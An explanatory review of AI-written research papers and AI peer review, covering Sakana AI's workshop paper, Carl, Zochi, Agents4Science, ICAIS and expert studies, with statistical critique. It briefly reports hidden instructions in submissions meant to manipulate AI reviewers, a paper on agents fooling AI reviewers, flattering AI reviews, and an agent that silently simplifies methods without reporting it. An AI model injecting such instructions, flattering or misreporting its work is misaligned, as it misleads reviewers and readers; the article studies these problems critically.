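The worst problem was that the test data overlapped with the training data. The code drew both sets of expressions at random from the same small pool without removing duplicates, although the paper says that the 200 test expressions were "not seen during training". Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times and report that about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

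The true overlap was probably much higher. Each expression combines two digits from 1 to 9 with an operator, so with the two operators the team used in this check, there are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible expressions. The chance that 1,000 random training draws miss a particular one is

$$\left(\frac{161}{162}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.002$$

About 99.8% of the test questions should therefore also have been in the training set. Even with four operators, the figure would be about 95%. Counting each repeated test question only once, but still dividing by all 200, gives the team's 57%. That calculation isn't in the paper, but anyone can check it against the published code. If it is right, the network had already been trained on nearly all the answers, so the experiment hardly tested the paper's title question about generalisation.

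Reviewers could hardly have found this from a four-page paper that said the test expressions were new.

### From 161 ideas to three papers

Nobody edited the papers, but people did a lot of selecting. Yamada and colleagues list how much material the system generated for each paper they submitted.

| Paper | Ideas | Experiment runs | Drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training penalty | 25 (shared) | 8 | 24 |
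| Wrong labels | 25 (shared) | 6 | 7 |
| Crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 |
| Total | 161 | 30 | 37 |

People chose what to keep at every step. They picked ideas that suited the workshop and seemed feasible for the models of the time. They dropped experiments if the code failed or didn't match the hypothesis. Then they checked the drafts for broken references, missing figures, repeated graphics and excess length. Yamada and colleagues said in 2025 that they also judged the drafts on coherence and scientific quality.

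For the pest paper, people also steered the system before it generated any ideas, by changing the instructions to favour fields such as agriculture and public health and by choosing several real-world datasets. They then selected the one idea out of 136 that fitted the pest images well.

These checks didn't catch everything. The paper on wrong labels went to reviewers with question marks in place of the references for its three datasets. The successful paper got through a check that was supposed to confirm that the code implemented the idea correctly.

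The two accounts also give different numbers of ideas. The 2025 report describes two batches of around twenty, whereas the later table lists 25 and 136. This difference is too large to be rounding. The table is probably more reliable because it is more detailed.

The team argues that without selection, the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with many worse ones, at greater total cost. This is a good answer to the suspicion that people secretly improved the papers. But it doesn't mean the system's success rate is one in three, because the three papers were the ones experienced researchers liked best out of 37 drafts. Yamada and colleagues accept this, and say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, not how often it would.

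In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, a senior member of the team, put the cost at around $140 per paper. That figure seems to exclude the discarded runs and the hours people spent choosing papers.

### What one acceptance in three shows

Suppose each paper has the same probability $p$ of acceptance and the decisions are independent. The probability of exactly one acceptance among three papers is

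$$P(1 \text{ of } 3) = 3\,p\,(1-p)^2$$

The 3 is there because any of the three papers could be the successful one. The table gives the probability of every possible result for three values of $p$. An average submission to this workshop had a 70% chance of success.

| Chance of acceptance per paper | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.03 | **0.19** | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.34 | **0.44** | 0.19 | 0.03 |
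| 10% | 0.73 | **0.24** | 0.03 | 0.001 |

One acceptance among three papers is most probable if each paper had about a 30% chance, but it is only 2.3 times as probable at 30% as at 70%, and 1.8 times as probable as at 10%. From this result alone, the usual 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the papers were as good as the average submission or so poor that reviewers would nearly always reject them.

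Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70% of submissions.

The individual scores are slightly more informative than the count of acceptances. The other two papers averaged 4.67 and 3.00, which suggests that even the selected papers were on the whole weaker than the workshop's usual submissions, though there were only nine scores in total.

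A larger test would give a much better estimate of the chance that a system's papers are accepted. With 20 papers, the expected number of acceptances is about 14 if each paper has a 70% chance, six if it has 30% and two if it has 10%, and these are far enough apart to distinguish. But 20 papers would need 60 reviews at three per paper, and they would have to be a random sample of the system's output to show how good it usually is.

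### Carl and Zochi

Autoscience announced its system, Carl, on 3 March 2025, slightly before Sakana AI's result. *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (AI News, 2025) reports that the accepted papers were in ICLR's Tiny Papers track, for very short work. According to Undark (2026), three of four papers were accepted, with varying amounts of human input. In April 2025, the company added a full-length workshop paper and said that people had edited only its citations and formatting (Buntz, *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl...*, 2025).

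ACL, a more selective venue, accepted a paper by Intology's system, Zochi, for its 2025 main conference, according to the company's announcement (reposted as *Zochi publishes a paper*). The paper is about weaknesses in language models' safeguards. The main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about 20% (ACL, 2025). The paper's meta-review score was 4 out of 5, which Intology said put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

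| | The AI Scientist | Carl | Zochi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results | ICLR 2025 workshops, including Tiny Papers | ACL 2025 main conference |
| Result | 1 of 3 scored high enough, then withdrawn | 3 of 4 accepted, and later a full-length paper | 1 of 1 accepted |
| Scores | 6, 7, 6 for the best paper | On average a recommendation to reject, according to Sakana AI | Meta-review score of 4 |
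| What people did | Set the topic; chose the ideas, runs and drafts | Wrote the related-work sections; polished the text; fixed citations and formatting | Set the topic; made the figures; checked results and code; answered reviewers |

The developers dispute how to compare these results. In a footnote to its announcement, Sakana AI argued that people had written parts of Carl's papers and that the Tiny Papers track has a lower bar. It added that reviewers had on average recommended rejecting the papers, and that the track accepted them because it aims to be inclusive. Autoscience replied, in Buntz's account, that Carl had a higher acceptance rate, and that its papers had passed a meta-review, which Sakana AI's paper did not go through, and had gone to standard workshops instead of a niche one for negative results.

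Each company has a point, but the acceptance rates are weak evidence for Autoscience. If the two systems' papers had been equally likely to be accepted, and four of the seven got in, Carl would still have had three or more of the acceptances 37% of the time. Sakana AI's objection that the bar was low is stronger, though it applies to the Tiny Papers track and not obviously to Carl's later full-length paper.

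Yamada and colleagues also play down Zochi because people steered its experiments and made its figures. Intology says this was true of Zochi's earlier workshop papers, and that people now help only with preparing the manuscript. According to its own announcement, however, staff also reviewed the paper internally several times, verified all the results and code before submission, and wrote the replies to reviewers. An earlier version had also been accepted at an ICLR workshop, so the work had already been through review. Intology's claim that Zochi passed peer review "independently" is therefore too strong. Still, getting a paper into ACL with this much help is more impressive than getting one into a workshop with less.

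All these submissions date from the first half of 2025, and the models behind them are long outdated, so the tests provide little evidence about what the systems of late 2026 could do. When *Scientific American* covered the *Nature* article in 2026, it still used Zochi's paper as its example of a main-conference acceptance.

### What acceptance certifies

Acceptance at a workshop means that a few researchers found a paper credible and interesting enough to discuss, not that anyone confirmed its results. Yamada and colleagues advise against taking their system's findings at face value and suggest treating its papers as hints for people to follow up. Clune called the papers "okay but not great".

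Negative results make the problem worse. A sceptical reviewer looks for bugs when a paper reports that a method works, but is less suspicious when it reports that a method failed, although a broken experiment is a very common reason for failure. The workshop's focus on negative results therefore favoured a system that makes coding errors. Sakana AI defends the choice of venue by saying that science needs somewhere to publish negative results. That is true, but such results are useful only if the experiment was sound.

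Zochi's acceptance is stronger evidence in this respect, partly because ACL's main conference is more selective and partly because Intology's staff had checked the code. A similar check might have caught the overlapping data in Sakana AI's paper. But it also means the reviewers judged the combined work of Zochi and Intology's staff.

Peer review can't certify that an AI did the work, because reviewers see only the finished paper and can't tell whether a person fixed an experiment or rewrote a paragraph. Readers depend on the companies to say how much of each paper was human work. Sakana AI has made this easier to check by releasing its code, the three papers and its own critical notes on them. Yamada and colleagues object that Carl and Zochi are not openly available, so outsiders can't tell how often people intervened.

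### Experiments on volunteers

Reviewers volunteer to help other researchers. A company that sends them AI-written papers gets free expert testing, and often publicity as well.

Sakana AI took more care than it strictly needed to. It asked permission, kept the number of papers small, let reviewers opt out and withdrew the successful paper. Yamada and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reviewers learned in advance that some papers might be AI-generated, but also that they learned of the experiment only afterwards. Most likely, reviewers had a general warning before reviewing and heard the details later. Intology submitted only one paper to avoid burdening reviewers, but its announcement doesn't mention any agreement with ACL or any warning to them.

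Warning reviewers that a few submissions are machine-written can make their scores harder to interpret. Reviewers who know this may read all the submissions more suspiciously, including the 40 that people wrote. The reviewers who opt out may also be the ones who most dislike AI-written work, which would leave a friendlier group. Neither effect is a good reason to withhold the warning.

Protecting reviewers also conflicts with learning how good a system is. The team could have sent every draft to the workshop instead of choosing among them, but it was right not to, because there were almost as many drafts as human submissions. However, this selection also made the success rate unknowable.

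The burden on reviewers would grow quickly if developers were less restrained about submitting papers. Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that the company sometimes produces more papers than its own staff can read. It is hard to justify asking unpaid reviewers to read what the company can't.

Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written submissions and that authors must disclose how they used AI. Sui also admitted that conferences and journals usually can't detect AI-written work reliably, so the rule mostly stops people who are honest about using AI. It also prevents anyone from openly repeating Sakana AI's test at ICLR's main conference, where acceptance would mean more.

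Disclosing that a paper is AI-written also causes a problem, because reviewers are then no longer blind to its origin. Sakana AI has asked whether reviewers should judge the science first and learn its origin later. A workshop at NeurIPS (2026) instead requires full disclosure in a separate track for research done mainly by AI. Authors must name the system they used, provide its logs, code and prompts, and say what people contributed.

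## Conferences for papers written by AI

Agents4Science, a one-day online conference in October 2025, required every paper to name an AI system as its first author. Researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI organised it, and AI systems did the first round of reviewing. Since everyone knew the papers were AI-written, the conference couldn't compare them blind with human work. But it drew 315 submissions, whereas the companies had each submitted a handful of papers. Authors at the conference also had no reason to hide what the AI had done.

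Agents4Science asked authors to treat the AI like the sole first author of an ordinary paper. The AI had to write the code and text and make the figures, while people could suggest ideas, check outputs and give feedback. Papers that relied heavily on laboratory work by people were not eligible. The organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that almost two thirds of the complete submissions were about AI and machine learning, and that only 16.7% of the accepted papers involved a specialised research agent. Most authors used ordinary commercial models, so the conference is better evidence about researchers using chatbots than about systems that run on their own.

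### From 315 submissions to 48 papers

| Stage | Papers left | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 315 | |
| Complete | 253 | Organisers, who desk rejected 62 incomplete submissions |
| Average AI score of 4.0 or more | 79 | Three AI reviewers |
| Accepted | 48 | Organisers, using the AI reviews and one human review |

The AI reviewers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each scored every complete paper from 1 to 6 under the NeurIPS 2025 guidelines. All three had the same instructions, which the organisers had adjusted on past ICLR papers to bring the models' scores closer to the average human scores. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), whose team entered a paper to get the AI reviewers' feedback, adds that the models also saw sample ICLR reviews. This setup is sensible, but nearly all of those ICLR papers were presumably written by people, and AI-written papers can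 go wrong in different ways.

One human expert then read each of the 79 remaining papers without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers made the final decisions by "synthesizing" the human and AI feedback. They give no formula, so it isn't clear how much the expert's opinion counted, or whether a paper the expert disliked could be accepted because of high AI scores. Outsiders could try to work this out from Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions*, which lists each paper's AI and human scores and the results of an automated audit of its code.

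### Strict and generous AI reviewers

The three models differed greatly in severity.

| AI reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's high scores didn't by themselves favour any paper, because Gemini scored all of them, but they made the cut-off easier to reach. A paper needed 12 points in total, so a 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the others were enough.

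In Science Media Centre's *First conference for entirely AI-authored research papers* (2025), David Powers, a computer scientist at Flinders University who attended, said that Gemini gave "the vast majority" of papers a 6. Gemini's average score was 4.23, so it can't have given a 6 to more than about 65% of all the papers, even if every other paper got a 1. Powers may have been thinking of the 79 papers that went on to human experts.

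The distances in the table suggest that those experts scored the papers much lower than the AI reviewers did. If Gemini never scored a paper lower than the expert did, which is probably close to the truth, the human average was 2.73 below Gemini's. Gemini could give at most 6, so the human average was at most about 3.3, while the AI average for the same papers was at least 4.0. Some of that drop is regression to the mean, because the organisers picked these papers for their high AI scores.

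Bianchi and colleagues describe GPT-5 and Claude as the models most aligned with the human experts. This may overstate the agreement, because the distance between scores mostly reflects how harshly each reviewer scores. If the experts averaged around 3, a reviewer that gave every paper a 3 without reading it might have matched their scores just as closely. A correlation between AI and human scores would show whether the models could tell better papers from worse ones, but they don't report one. The correlation of 0.48 they report is the average between pairs of AI reviewers.

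The AI reviewers look better in their written reviews. One model found that a result was 0.0148 in a paper's text but 0.005 in its table. All three found that another paper's abstract didn't match its contents. A model and a human expert independently criticised a transport study for covering only two overlapping lines at off-peak times.

Flattery was the main weakness of the AI reviews, especially Gemini's. Gemini called one paper on human-like text generation "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that the experiments were unfinished or the authors had shown only the good results.

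Authors can also try to exploit AI reviewers. An automated scan found two submissions with instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither. One of the three top-award papers listed in Agents4Science's *Conference Recording* (2025) was about whether a research agent can fool AI reviewers with convincing but unsound papers.

### The 174 papers no expert read

The organisers did not send human experts the 174 complete papers that scored below the cut-off, so it is unknown how many good papers the AI reviewers rejected. The human verdicts on the other 79 show only how often the AI reviewers passed undeserving papers, and even this is uncertain because the AI reviews also influenced the final decisions.

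Expert review of even a small sample of the 174 rejected papers would have helped a lot. The organisers could have picked 30 at random and mixed them in with the papers that passed the cut, without telling the experts which were which. If the experts had found none of the 30 worth accepting, the organisers could have been fairly confident that at most about one in ten of the rejected papers was good enough. That could still mean 16 or 17 papers, which is a lot compared with the 48 accepted.

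The main reason to screen papers with AI before experts read them is to save expert hours, but without evidence that the screening is accurate, it is hard to recommend outside conferences for AI-written papers. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes an optional AI check before people read conference submissions. It has to assume that the check is as accurate as one full review, and then tests what happens if it isn't. AAAI, a large AI conference, took a more cautious approach with its 2026 submissions, using AI reviews that gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers.

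### How much the AI did

Authors had to rate the AI's contribution to the hypothesis, the experiments, the analysis and the writing, using four bands that ran from almost entirely human to at least 95% AI. According to Powers, the share of submissions in the top AI band rose from under a third for the hypothesis to over half for the writing.

Authors put all four stages in the top band for AI involvement in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve more human input.

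The numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion. The percentages for accepted papers are consistent with seven of 47 being fully AI-driven (one paper seems to be missing from the count), as were about 59 of the submissions. Roughly 12% of the fully AI-driven papers were therefore accepted, compared with about 21% of the others. A gap of this size would occur by chance more than one time in ten. The difference almost vanishes for the broader group of papers in which AI did more than half the work at every stage, which made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers.

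These are also the authors' own estimates, and they had reason to exaggerate their use of AI because the conference required an AI first author. Researchers elsewhere have reason to play it down. Even the number of accepted papers that were fully AI-generated is disputed. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes the research system behind one of them, puts the total at five. The Denario team generated that paper on a laptop with a very limited dataset, and thinks it would need improvements before going to a journal.

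If human input helped, one likely reason is that people caught mistakes. Two economists, Min Min Fong and Abhishek Nagaraj, worked with an AI to study San Francisco's decision to cut towing fees for people on low incomes. They concluded that lower fees helped people get their cars back, and their paper won one of the three top awards. But Fong told Science News, in *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (2025), that the AI kept giving the wrong date for the new rule, and that she had to find the right one in the original source. The study compared how outcomes changed after the rule for people it affected and people it didn't, so using the wrong date would assign some tows to the wrong period.

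The AI contributed more to the winning paper on job marketplaces. Silvia Terragni, an engineer at the freelancing company Upwork, described the firm's problems to ChatGPT and asked for paper ideas, one of which became the paper. It used language models to simulate employers and job seekers. An economics professor who reviewed it found it "really interesting" and its results well supported. Powers, who also admired it, reported that the AI systems had supplied economic knowledge the team lacked, but tended to lose focus and wrote code that was hard to adapt. Terragni's team chose which of ChatGPT's ideas to pursue, and it is hard to say how much that choice contributed to the paper's success.

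### What people found wrong

False references were the most common problem anyone counted. The organisers' software searched the web for every reference, flagged those it couldn't find and posted a public notice of concern. It flagged references in 142 of the 253 papers, though some of these flags were probably false alarms, since an obscure but real source can be hard to find. Still, some authors also complained that a high proportion of the AI's references were invented or barely relevant.

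Authors also reported that the models presented findings as significant when the evidence was weak. Others said the models struggled to come up with experiments beyond the templates they had been given.

Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed some of the papers, told Science News that the ones she read were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". She also warned that an AI's technical skill can "mask poor scientific judgment". Hers is one person's view of a few papers, but the organisers heard similar comments from other human reviewers, who found some of the work correct but uncreative. Sakana AI's team found a different problem in its own workshop paper, where the experiment itself was broken. Reviewers at Agents4Science may have missed similar bugs.

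Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, looked for weaknesses in how the papers hang together. They took 247 submissions to Agents4Science and 143 papers from FARS, an automated research system, and matched each with a human-written paper on a similar problem. They then measured six faults, among them:

- sections and figures that the rest of the paper never refers to
- claims in the introduction with nothing leading up to them
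- earlier work cited without any comparison or explanation
- tables of results without a single concrete example

A combined score identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Existing AI reviewers that read the full text (not the ones the conference used) identified it in at most 68.5%.

Much of this gap may not come from AI authorship. All the human-written papers had been accepted at leading venues, while Agents4Science rejected about four fifths of its complete submissions. Oh and colleagues also found that ICLR submissions with higher fault scores received lower ratings, so the measures partly reflect a paper's quality, whoever wrote it. A fairer test would compare the AI papers with rejected human ones. But the faults are hard to remove. When Oh and colleagues told a model what the measures were and asked it to revise a paper, the scores improved but the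 reasoning didn't.

### The conference on AiraXiv

A month after Agents4Science, the International Conference on AI Scientists (ICAIS) in Beijing took both AI-generated and human-written papers. It used AiraXiv, a publishing platform with built-in AI reviewers. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built the platform and describe the results in *An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists*. Most of them work at Westlake University, which helped to organise the conference (UChicago CS, 2025, *UChicago Researchers Help Launch First International Conference on AI Scientists in Beijing*).

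Three AI reviewers scored each submission, and a human expert made the final decision, even for papers with low AI scores. This conference therefore gives some idea of what AI screening would miss.

| | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated papers | 82 | 26 | 31.7% |
| Human-written papers | 32 | 16 | 50.0% |
| Total | 114 | 42 | 36.8% |

The human papers did better, but with only 32 of them, a difference this large would come up by chance nearly one time in ten.

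The correlation between the AI scores and the human decisions was 0.43. This is stronger than it sounds, because a decision has only two values. Even if the experts had accepted the papers with the highest AI scores, the correlation would have been only about 0.8. Pan and colleagues also report an AUC of 0.78, which means that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher AI score than a randomly chosen rejected one 78% of the time.

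That would not be good enough for a strict first filter. If the scores of accepted and rejected papers are both roughly bell-shaped and equally spread out, a filter that rejected the lower-scoring half would discard about a quarter of the papers the experts accepted. Keeping only the top 31%, the share that passed the AI reviewers at Agents4Science, would discard more than 40%. Even a perfect ranking would discard about 15% at that cutoff, because the experts accepted 37% of papers. These estimates are rough, and the two conferences used different AI reviewers, so they don't show how many good papers Agents4Science lost.

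The real agreement may also be lower. Agents4Science hid the AI scores from its human experts, but Pan and colleagues don't report doing so. If their experts saw the AI scores, some of the correlation could come from the experts following them.

AI reviewers scored AI-generated papers lower than human-written ones, among both accepted and rejected papers. Pan and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewers did not systematically favour AI writing. The result makes a strong bias unlikely, but the reviewers could still have mildly favoured AI papers if those papers were even weaker than their scores suggest.

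The complete set of AI reviews took 10.3 hours on average. Authors used the time to upload new versions of 19.3% of the submissions, and the AI reviewers generally gave the new versions higher scores. The papers may have improved, or the authors may have learned what raises the AI reviewers' scores. Blind human ratings of both versions would show which happened.

### A test bed or a parody

Some critics thought Agents4Science shouldn't have taken place. Raffaele Ciriello of the University of Sydney told the Science Media Centre that it was closer to satire than to scholarship. In his view, science is a shared human activity of interpretation and criticism, and a machine that turns data into conclusions takes no part in it. He would presumably object even if every paper were flawless, so acceptance rates are irrelevant to his argument. Wechsler's comments partly support a weaker version of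 it, since she found correct work that nobody seemed to have had a good reason to do.

Hussein Abbass of UNSW Canberra objected to AI authorship, arguing that an AI can't consent to being an author or be held accountable for the work. Karin Verspoor of RMIT University worried more about the reviewing. She argued that language models are least reliable when dealing with work that goes beyond what is known, as research is supposed to do.

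The organisers answer that researchers already use AI for all of this, and that bans encourage them to hide it. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) describes the event as a low-risk place to observe what AI can do, whether the papers turn out to be real advances or "instructive failures". This is a good argument, and the best evidence for it is that most of the critics' material on false references and flattering reviews comes from data the organisers published. Armin Chitizadeh, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Sydney, had worried about letting AI review papers. After attending, he said that the AI reviewers often missed the core ideas, but he praised the conference for its openness.

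As an experiment, however, it had no comparison group. In Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*, Matthew Gombolay of the Georgia Institute of Technology suggested a better design, in which an existing conference would randomly assign papers to human or AI review and later check which route had led to more breakthroughs. Breakthroughs are rare and can take years to recognise, so this would need a very large conference and a long follow-up. The same article quotes James Evans of the University of Chicago, who doubted that such agreeable models would produce the conflict that pathbreaking work needs. Evans nevertheless organised ICAIS a month later.

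### Successors in 2026

At least two conferences adopted the format in 2026, and both tried to make the papers easier to check. Claw4S, with chairs mainly from Stanford and Princeton, asked for "skills" (step-by-step instructions that an AI agent can run), each with a short research note, by 5 April. According to Claw4S's *Conference for Claws* (2026), an agent runs and scores each submission, and the human chairs check the scores and make the final decisions. Half of the score depends on whether the work runs and whether another agent can reproduce the results. The rest covers rigour, clarity and how easily other fields could adapt the method. This should catch a lot of broken code, but none of the five criteria covers whether the result is new or important, which was Wechsler's complaint.

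The Conference for AI Scientists (CAISc), planned by the research group Lossfunk and the Indian university BITS Pilani for July 2026, divided its submissions into two tracks. One was for problems whose answers software can check, such as finding the tightest way to pack shapes. The other was for open-ended research, which a panel of AI reviewers would assess first. CAISc's *Call For Papers* (2026) promised that human experts would do the final review in both tracks and required authors to record where people had intervened.

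Neither conference seems to have published submission or acceptance figures, so the best data on AI screening still come from the models of 2025.

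## In-depth reviews of AI-written papers by recruited experts

Conferences assign papers to whichever suitable volunteers are available, and those volunteers may never have worked on a paper's research question. The paper from Yamada and colleagues scored well at an ICLR workshop, but they later found faults in it by reading the code. Several studies published in 2026 instead recruited experts whose knowledge suited the papers. The experts' verdicts varied widely between studies. In one, they firmly rejected both AI-written papers, while in another they rated AI papers about as highly as published work.

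### Agents on two open questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, worked with two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public. They gave an AI agent the main question of each paper, and one of that paper's human authors reviewed what the agent wrote. The agent couldn't look up the answer because the papers weren't public. Each reviewer had already spent months on the same problem.

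Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose program that lets a model operate a computer and delegate tasks to copies of itself. Each had $3,000 for model use, further credit for computing hardware, full internet access and five days, later extended to six. The organisers patched a bug that kept crashing the sessions. They also asked for rewrites because the first versions of both papers were too hard to follow.

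The first question, called Personas, was whether one can split a language model's characteristic behaviour into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second was called TabPFN, after a model that makes predictions from tables of data. It was how to build an alarm that goes off when new data make such a model less accurate. The alarm had to use something specific to this type of model.

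The reviewers used a NeurIPS-style form.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had made several choices after seeing results. The agent picked five traits, such as "cheerful" and "verbose", without giving a principled reason, and its findings didn't hold for a set of ten. It mainly measured each trait by counting words from a list. It had also trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the count could rise even if little else about the model's behaviour changed.

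Viet Nguyen's main objection to the TabPFN paper was that the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could. He called this "proof by example". He agreed from his own experience that the tested signals don't work, which a less specialised reviewer might not have known. The agent then recommended an alarm that didn't use the model's internals, which Nguyen recognised as either one published method or part of another. The alarm also did much worse on real changes in data than on artificial ones, scoring 0.60 on real changes and 0.76 on artificial ones, on a measure where guessing gives 0.5.

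Both reviewers found the prose very hard to read. The Personas paper had no charts of its results in the main text. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have desk rejected them.

### How the papers went wrong

The team also spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026). In the logs, the agents showed good engineering but poor judgement. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

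But the agents gave up on those ideas too quickly. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, mostly after tests on small or artificial datasets. It had about 110 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Their own reviewing assistant never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which probably explains some of the unreadable prose. One of these AI reviews included a complaint about "a 40-line hedged block that argues with hypothetical reviewers".

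The logs partly address Africa's suspicion about choices made after the fact. The agents did change their claims as results came in, but usually from an attractive claim to a duller one that the evidence supported better. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden experiments or misrepresented data in the papers.

### How much two rejections can show

Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance that an agent would produce a paper its reviewer rated at least a weak accept. The median was 30%, and answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%. The two rejections provide little evidence against the median forecast, because if each paper had an independent 30% chance, both would fail 49% of the time. The collaborators were more clearly wrong about engineering, since nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

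The reviewers also had a stake in the outcome, since each had a competing answer to the same question, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that he said he wouldn't put in a real review. An outside reviewer would not have had a competing paper in mind. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and that one core member is an author of the human TabPFN paper.

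Bias could have lowered the scores, but it probably doesn't explain the rejections. Anyone can check the reviewers' objections about page count, missing charts and overlap with earlier methods. The AI reviewers, which had no competing papers, raised many of the same objections.

The team repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for writing. It found a real dataset with the right kind of change, but otherwise the team saw many of the same failures. Newer models have since come out, and the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Claude Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research.

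### Five AI papers among fifteen published ones

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable verdict in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*. Their research agent, built on general models such as GPT-5, wrote five papers on detecting and grading diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Ten experts in AI for healthcare rated these alongside 15 human-written papers on the same task, five each from the MICCAI, ISBI and BIBM conferences. The experts did not know where any paper came from.

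They scored five criteria from 1 to 5. On coverage, meaning how comprehensive the experiments were, the AI papers averaged 3.44 and the human comparison averaged 3.68, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. Wu and colleagues describe the AI papers as competitive on novelty, coherence, clarity and reproducibility.

The paper's more prominent score for the AI-written papers, 4.60 out of 10, comes from an AI reviewer, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer. The same reviewer gave the MICCAI papers 4.86, the BIBM papers 4.06 and the ISBI papers 3.74. According to the abstract, the AI-written papers approach MICCAI quality and "consistently" surpass papers from the other two conferences. But with only five papers from each conference, the leads over BIBM and ISBI are not statistically significant, and the human scores were only "broadly aligned" across the groups. The AI reviewer had recommended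 accepting early drafts of the papers that Africa and Nguyen later rejected.

Using a single task makes the comparison fairer in one way, because no group benefits from a more appealing topic. Choosing retinopathy grading also makes the work easier for the agent. The task has public datasets, standard measures and plenty of open code to adapt, so much of the judgement that the agents lacked in the two case studies has already gone into setting up the problem. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 19 medical tasks, but the ten experts read only five papers, all on this one task.

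Wu and colleagues found human-written papers by keyword search and favoured highly cited ones, which sets a high standard. But specialists may well recognise a highly cited paper in their own field, and its method may no longer seem new to them.

Wu and colleagues also removed the human papers' original fonts, templates and layout. This was necessary because a conference template would have immediately identified them as human-written, but it also removed part of what reviewers normally judge. The agents in the case studies lost marks for presentation, and Wu and colleagues list better figures among the improvements their system needs. The wording was unchanged, so experts could still have guessed which papers were AI-written.

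*MedCaseAgent* (2026) tested whether experts could distinguish AI-written from published reports on patients with rare diseases. Each of 32 clinicians saw five pairs of reports, with one of each kind on the same case, and picked the one they thought a model had written. Most were right on three or fewer pairs, which the study treats as a failure to tell the reports apart consistently. This is a lenient test of blinding, because a clinician who could pick the AI report 65% of the time would still get three or fewer of the five pairs right 57% of the time.

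None of the five criteria in the retinopathy study covered whether the results were correct. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that when a planned method is too complicated, their system may simplify parts of it in the code without reporting the change. The experts didn't see the code.

### Ten papers that AI reviewers had accepted

In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) compared six research agents on machine learning topics. They summarised eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025, another large conference, and adapted the summaries to the inputs each agent accepts. The agents produced 45 papers, eight of which were too short to review. The AI reviewers built for the ICAIS conference accepted ten of the other 37.

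Three reviewers then assessed each of the ten papers. All had at least graduate-level research experience in machine learning, and most were active researchers or faculty who had reviewed for major conferences. Gaddipati and colleagues told the reviewers that AI had written every paper, so that they wouldn't read them too charitably. The reviewers scored the papers and said whether they had noticed hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported claims.

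| Research agent | Model | Reviews reporting invented or unsupported claims | Overall ratings (out of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | o3-mini | 59% | Average of 3.2, with one strong accept |
| CycleResearcher | CycleResearcher-12B | 33% | Mostly rejections, with two borderline accepts |
| Tiny Scientist | GPT-4o | 67% | Between reject and borderline reject on average |
| AI-Researcher | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 100% | Strong reject from all three reviewers |

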